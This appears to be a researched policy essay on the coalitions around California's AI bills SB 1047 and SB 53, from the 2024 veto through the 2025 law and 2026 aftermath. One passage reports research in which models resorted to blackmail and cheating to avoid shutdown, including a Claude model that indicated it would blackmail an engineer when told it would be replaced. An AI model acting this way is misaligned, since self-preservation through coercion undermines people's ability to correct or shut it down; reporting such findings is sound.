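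A more united public-interest side would probably not have saved SB 1047, judging by the fate of AB 3048, though one bill cannot settle the matter. AB 3048 would have required web browsers to let people tell every site at once not to sell or share their data. Williams, whose organisation EPIC campaigns for privacy, reported widespread support from civil society, and the state's privacy agency co-sponsored the bill. The Chamber opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it in the same month as SB 1047, writing that developers should address the design questions before regulators did. The split among senior Democrats and AI experts, who were harder for him to ignore, seems more likely to have affected his decision on SB 1047.

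### How did each side respond?

The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each house, but the bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of that. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

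The sponsors differed in tone, as they had during the campaign. Nathan Calvin told White and Korte that what began as "an intra-tech fight" had become something broader, but that supporters had faced an industry unused to real regulation. Teri Olle was angrier, writing in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the public was still "at the mercy of Big Tech". She called it "ironic" that Newsom had chosen Li, an outspoken opponent, to help lead an expert group on guardrails. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said the bill had energised young people across the country and that his group would keep campaigning.

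Labour leaders connected the veto to harms workers already faced. SAG-AFTRA said people were already experiencing the dangers of AI while its promise was "yet to come", and called for urgent regulation. Lorena Gonzalez, leader of the California Labor Federation, told the Los Angeles Times that Newsom thought even smart regulations slowed innovation, which she called his "favorite word". Consumer Watchdog worked mainly on present harms, but its *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* said the veto of SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic harms, "stings the most" among vetoes that included bills on children's data, browser privacy and autonomous vehicles. It wrongly listed Anthropic among the opponents of SB 1047, though the company had said the final bill was good on balance.

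In its review of the session, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2024) counted SB 1047 among "four dangerous bills" whose defeat was a victory for privacy, and wrote that it had opposed the bill. Its registered position in June had been "support if amended", so either its view had hardened or it was describing its earlier position loosely. It also criticised a "shaky self-certification mechanism", although the legislature had removed the advance safety finding and added compulsory outside audits. In the same review, EFF condemned Newsom's veto of AB 3048, arguing that the state could not wait for companies to support privacy rules voluntarily, much as Wiener had argued about AI companies and safety.

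Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that his organisation was not against AI regulation, "just the opposite", and that California could lead on it. But he objected that developers might be liable for other people's changes to their models. CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom and offered to work with him on the "safety and transparency of frontier AI models", as long as new rules followed national standards.

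Pelosi praised the governor within an hour of the veto. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), she thanked him for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, "not big tech", to dominate AI. The investor Marc Andreessen thanked him for rejecting "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", although much of the veto message was about the need to prevent a catastrophe. Ball had also wanted the bill to fail, but he disliked Newsom's alternative. He feared that rules based on how AI is used would make people file paperwork whenever they wanted to do something new with it, even something harmless.

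## Did the groups come together on the 2025 law, SB 53?

After the veto, safety advocates could try another narrow bill on frontier models or join unions and AI ethics advocates behind a much wider one. They did some of each. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It required less of developers than SB 1047 and had support from more kinds of organisation. But the alliance formed around a single bill, and by December some of its members were complaining about the result.

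### A narrow bill or a popular front?

Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked on X whether people worried about existential risk should "join a popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill" that combined SB 1047 with rules on disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors. Dean Ball quoted him in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after the veto, and hoped the answer would be no. Ball considered the safety movement broadly friendly to technology. He thought that would change if it joined an "unholy alliance" with people who simply disliked AI, though he admitted that such an alliance might work.

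Ball suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules. SB 53 looked more like his proposal than Wiblin's. For the first half of 2025, it contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in that form, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of how senators felt about regulating frontier models.

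Wiener never added rules on discrimination, deepfakes or job loss to SB 53. He told an Assembly committee in July that other bills dealt with deepfakes and discrimination. One was AB 1018. In February, the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had announced a separate coalition of labour, consumer and technology-accountability groups for that bill (*Legislation to be Introduced to Protect Californians from AI-Driven Discrimination*, 2025).

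### The experts' report

Wiener was waiting for a report from experts whom Newsom had asked, after the veto, to study frontier models. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. In their final report, published in June 2025, they recommended that developers disclose how they test for and reduce risks, that companies report serious incidents, and that the law protect more whistleblowers. They also wanted independent evaluators to check developers' claims, an approach they called "trust but verify".

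The experts did not endorse any bill. They asked policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. But they took catastrophe seriously, and wrote that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since their March draft (quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025).

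The report was especially useful to Wiener because of who wrote it. He reminded the Assembly committee that the group included one of SB 1047's most vocal opponents, and Newsom could not easily dismiss experts he had chosen.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener described SB 53 at the July hearing as "a transparency bill, not a liability bill", according to CalMatters' transcript. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September, summarises the near-final text, which fits that description. The main duties applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had annual revenue above $500 million. They had to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assessed and reduced catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they released a new model. The bill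 did not set a safety standard that the framework had to meet.

Developers with less revenue had to publish only basic facts about their models, but they too had to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and obey the whistleblower rules.

SB 53 covered no broader a set of harms than SB 1047. It defined a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident had to involve a model giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

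| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, September 2025 | Earlier objection this met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Open-source groups: developers cannot vouch for other people's uses |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down copies under the developer's control | No such duty | Open-source developers' fear of a "kill switch" |
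| Customer records | Cluster operators keep them and show the Attorney General on request | No such rule | EFF: customers' privacy |
| Other harms of "comparable severity" | Included | Not included | EFF: vagueness |
| Changing the computing threshold | A state agency could do it | Only the legislature can, with yearly advice from a state department | Mozilla: too much power for a state board |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None; safety groups had asked for audits |
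| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the most serious risks | None from nonprofit groups |
| CalCompute | A plan, if funded | A plan, if funded | None |

SB 53 addressed most of the specific objections that digital-rights and open-source groups had raised in 2024, usually because Wiener had left out the disputed provision.

Some of the cuts came very late. In July the committee had added yearly audits starting in 2030, after its staff argued that developers should not assess themselves. By 5 September Wiener had removed the audits, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower rules. Staff wrote that he had made these changes to address opponents' concerns, and called the new penalties "much more lenient" than SB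 1047's.

### Who supported it?

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier analysis for the 16 July hearing, contains the first 2025 list with the new transparency rules. The table compares that list with the September list and the June 2024 list for SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Names on the list** | | | |
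| Support | 39 | 40 | 56 |
| Support if amended | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Oppose unless amended | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Oppose | 19 | 2 | 5 |
| **Selected organisations** | | | |
| Economic Security California Action | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| Encode Justice | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsor | Not listed | Not listed |
| Secure AI Project | Not listed | Sponsor | Sponsor |
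| SEIU California | Support | Support | Support |
| Latino Community Foundation | Support | Not listed | Not listed |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Support | Support |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Support if amended | Not listed | Not listed |
| Common Sense Media | Not listed | Support | Support |
| TechEquity Action | Not listed | Support | Support |
| Tech Oversight California | Not listed | Support | Support |
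| California Federation of Labor Unions | Not listed | Not listed | Support |
| Future of Life Institute | Not listed | Not listed | Support |
| Anthropic | Not listed | Not listed | Support |
| SAG-AFTRA | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The number of supporters barely changed between June 2024 and July 2025, especially if Encode, which appears on both 2025 lists under three names, is counted once. But only about half a dozen of the July 2025 supporters were companies or investors, down from 20 of 39 in June 2024. Their places went largely to nonprofits, including Common Sense Media, which advises parents about children's media; TechEquity's lobbying arm; and The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers. About half of the 16 names added by September belonged to groups for children, parents or young people.

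The Secure AI Project, another safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. The Action Fund is on neither 2025 list, but the change was smaller than it looks because Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's main spokesperson on SB 1047, attended the July hearing for Encode.

The lists also make support appear to have grown more than it did, because many groups had joined the SB 1047 campaign after June 2024. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the sponsors' count of supporters at the time of the veto. That count already included the Labor Federation, other unions and ParentsTogether, a parents' group. Compared with that coalition, SB 53 gained little new labour support, and most of its new supporters were child-safety, privacy and technology-accountability groups.

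Not every supporter of SB 1047 registered support for SB 53. SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women are missing from the committee's September list, but both had written to Newsom about SB 1047 only after it passed, so their absence is weak evidence that their positions changed. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) still counted celebrities among SB 53's backers.

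The Transparency Coalition was perhaps the most surprising supporter of SB 53. Its founders had complained in 2024 that the amended SB 1047 was too weak, but after that bill failed, one of them, Jai Jaisimha, spoke in favour of the even weaker SB 53 at the July 2025 hearing.

### Did the milder text win them over?

SB 53's milder text best explains the shorter list of opponents. In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce had said that no amount of fine-tuning could fix SB 1047. A year later it asked for amendments to SB 53 and thanked Wiener for the ones he had made. In its letter of support, Anthropic contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". But the Chamber of Progress's representative told the July hearing, "We love CalCompute but remain opposed to the rest of the bill."

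SB 53's milder text explains less of the support from nonprofit groups. Oakland Privacy probably liked that the know-your-customer rule was gone, but it said it supported an early draft partly because the whistleblower protections were broad. TechEquity had welcomed SB 1047's passage, so it did not need a weaker bill to support SB 53. Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California had not registered objections to SB 1047 in June 2024. These groups also backed SB 53 in July 2025, when it still covered contractors and was about to gain audits. Staff warned in September that some advocates might not have had time to reconsider their positions after the late cuts.

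These groups' response to SB 53 also suggests that the complaint about neglected harms was not their main reason for staying out in 2024. They did not stay out again, even though the new bill did not address discrimination or deepfakes either.

### Was it new evidence of risk?

Supporters said the evidence had grown. In their joint letter, the Secure AI Project and its allies quoted the experts' finding of "growing evidence" about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. In a July release from Encode, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio pointed to models that resorted to blackmail and cheating to avoid being shut down. In one such case, which committee staff described to legislators, Anthropic's researchers told a Claude model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail him.

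But most of the people who made this argument had already been worried. Bengio had supported SB 1047. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, said in a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops, an argument that would have been just as good a year earlier. New evidence may have influenced Newsom and wavering legislators, and it strengthened the experts' report, but it does not seem to be why child-safety groups joined.

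Those groups gave their reasons in a letter to Newsom on 24 September, which Encode (2025) published. Encode and Design It For Us, a youth group, headed the 23 signatories, who included Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and a suicide-prevention charity. They wrote that policymakers had failed to act when social media was new, and that "the same companies" were now leading the race to build advanced AI. They argued that rules like SB 53's could have allowed insiders such as Frances Haugen, who exposed Facebook's internal research, to speak out years earlier.

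They also pointed out that millions of young people already used advanced models through social media platforms. This exposure, and the harm it may already have been causing, gave children's groups a reason to care about frontier models without focusing on biological weapons. Encode and Fund Her had compared AI with social media in 2024, but now the organisations that had spent years fighting social media companies were making the comparison themselves.

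The more technical half of the letter probably came from the sponsors. It repeats long passages of their July letter almost word for word, including a statement that developers would report incidents to the Attorney General. Wiener had since made the Office of Emergency Services the recipient of those reports, as the signatories say on the first page. The section on social media is therefore better evidence of what the newcomers thought.

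### Was it the fight over federal limits?

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. It would have threatened laws on deepfakes and discrimination as well as catastrophic risk, so safety groups and harms-focused groups had the same reason to oppose it. The proposal had failed by the July hearing, where Wiener told the committee that the defeat made it "all the more important for California to act" and complained that Congress was doing "literally nothing".

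Economic Security Project's statement on the signing included a paragraph on the moratorium, which it said would have let the industry "act with impunity". But the 23 groups that wrote to Newsom in September did not mention it, and neither did the Secure AI Project and its allies in July. Groups wouldn't discuss every motive in a letter to a governor, and a shared campaign in Washington could have introduced people to each other. Still, the case for this explanation rests mainly on timing and on statements from the bill's author and one sponsor.

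Ordinary cooperation between the groups may have mattered just as much. Encode and Tech Oversight California both supported AB 1064, a bill on companion chatbots for children, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*. Common Sense Media sponsored that bill and in turn supported SB 53. There is no evidence of a formal bargain, but the exchange was more balanced than in 2024, when SAG-AFTRA and the women's groups supported a safety bill without any visible promise of help in return. Economic Security California Action also continued its own campaign against corporate power, promoting SB 53 in *California Legislature Advances Bills to Democratize AI Access* (2025) alongside a bill against software that helps companies fix prices.

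### Complaints after the signing

The coalition disagreed most sharply about whistleblower protections. In a December 2025 San Francisco Public Press report, *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said the protections had been "winnowed down to only certain people" and certain threats. She added that the law was "nowhere near good enough" if it was the only AI safety law California would ever pass. The Signals Network, another early supporter, called the narrowing "concerning".

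Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the limit on who could claim protection. He told the Public Press that if too many people qualified, some would use the protection unfairly against the companies, and that Encode took the labs' worries about trade secrets seriously. The year before, he had attacked the technology industry for trying to avoid regulation. He may have changed his mind, or he may have had to defend the compromise that got the bill signed because Encode was a sponsor.

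The critics were right that the law's whistleblower protections cover few people. They apply only to employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) added that outside auditors and consultants have no protection, and that a worker would have to show much more than a good-faith concern to qualify.

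But some of the criticism went too far. The Public Press's comparison table lists workers who speak up before harm occurs as "not protected". According to the committee's analysis, a covered employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and can also report a developer that breaks its own published framework. Neither kind of report requires harm to have occurred. Rosenberg's remark that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" is fairer as a description of how hard it is to predict 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

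Another complaint came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which argued in November 2025 that "mere transparency is insufficient" and that Congress should not adopt SB 53 as the national standard. Advocates had presented SB 53 as a first step, but companies soon used it as a reason not to go further in New York, where the legislature had passed a stricter frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act. According to the Public Press, OpenAI and a political committee funded partly by Andreessen Horowitz lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to bring that bill into line with SB 53. She proposed replacing its text with language taken almost entirely from the California law, though the bill's authors preserved some of its stronger provisions.

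The law also applied to very few companies at first. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) reported that, as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI was known to have enough revenue for the law's main duties to apply.

### Did they stay together in 2026?

There is little sign that SB 53's supporters ran another joint campaign in California in 2026. Wiener, who had held them together, was running for Congress and said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law. They still had a common opponent in President Trump, who in December 2025 ordered the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that did not comply. The order endangers labour's bills as much as the safety groups' law.

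In Sacramento, the unions went back to workplace bills. In October 2025, SEIU California, TechEquity Action and the United Auto Workers joined others in signing a letter, published by EFF (2025), that urged Newsom to sign SB 7, a workplace AI bill. The Labor Federation then sponsored SB 947, a 2026 bill against "robo bosses". It passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, according to the office of its author, Senator McNerney. SEIU and TechEquity also continued to support AB 1018, the discrimination bill. Bills like these made up much of the omnibus Wiblin had wanted, but unions and their allies pursued them separately from frontier safety.

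EFF had called SB 1047 misdirected, but no harms-focused group seems to have publicly said the same of SB 53. The groups that criticised the new law wanted it to protect more people or require more of developers. EFF appears to have taken no position on it. In its review of the 2025 session, EFF described its work as protecting privacy, fighting surveillance and promoting transparency, and began its list of wins with AB 566, a law that makes California's main privacy act easier to use.
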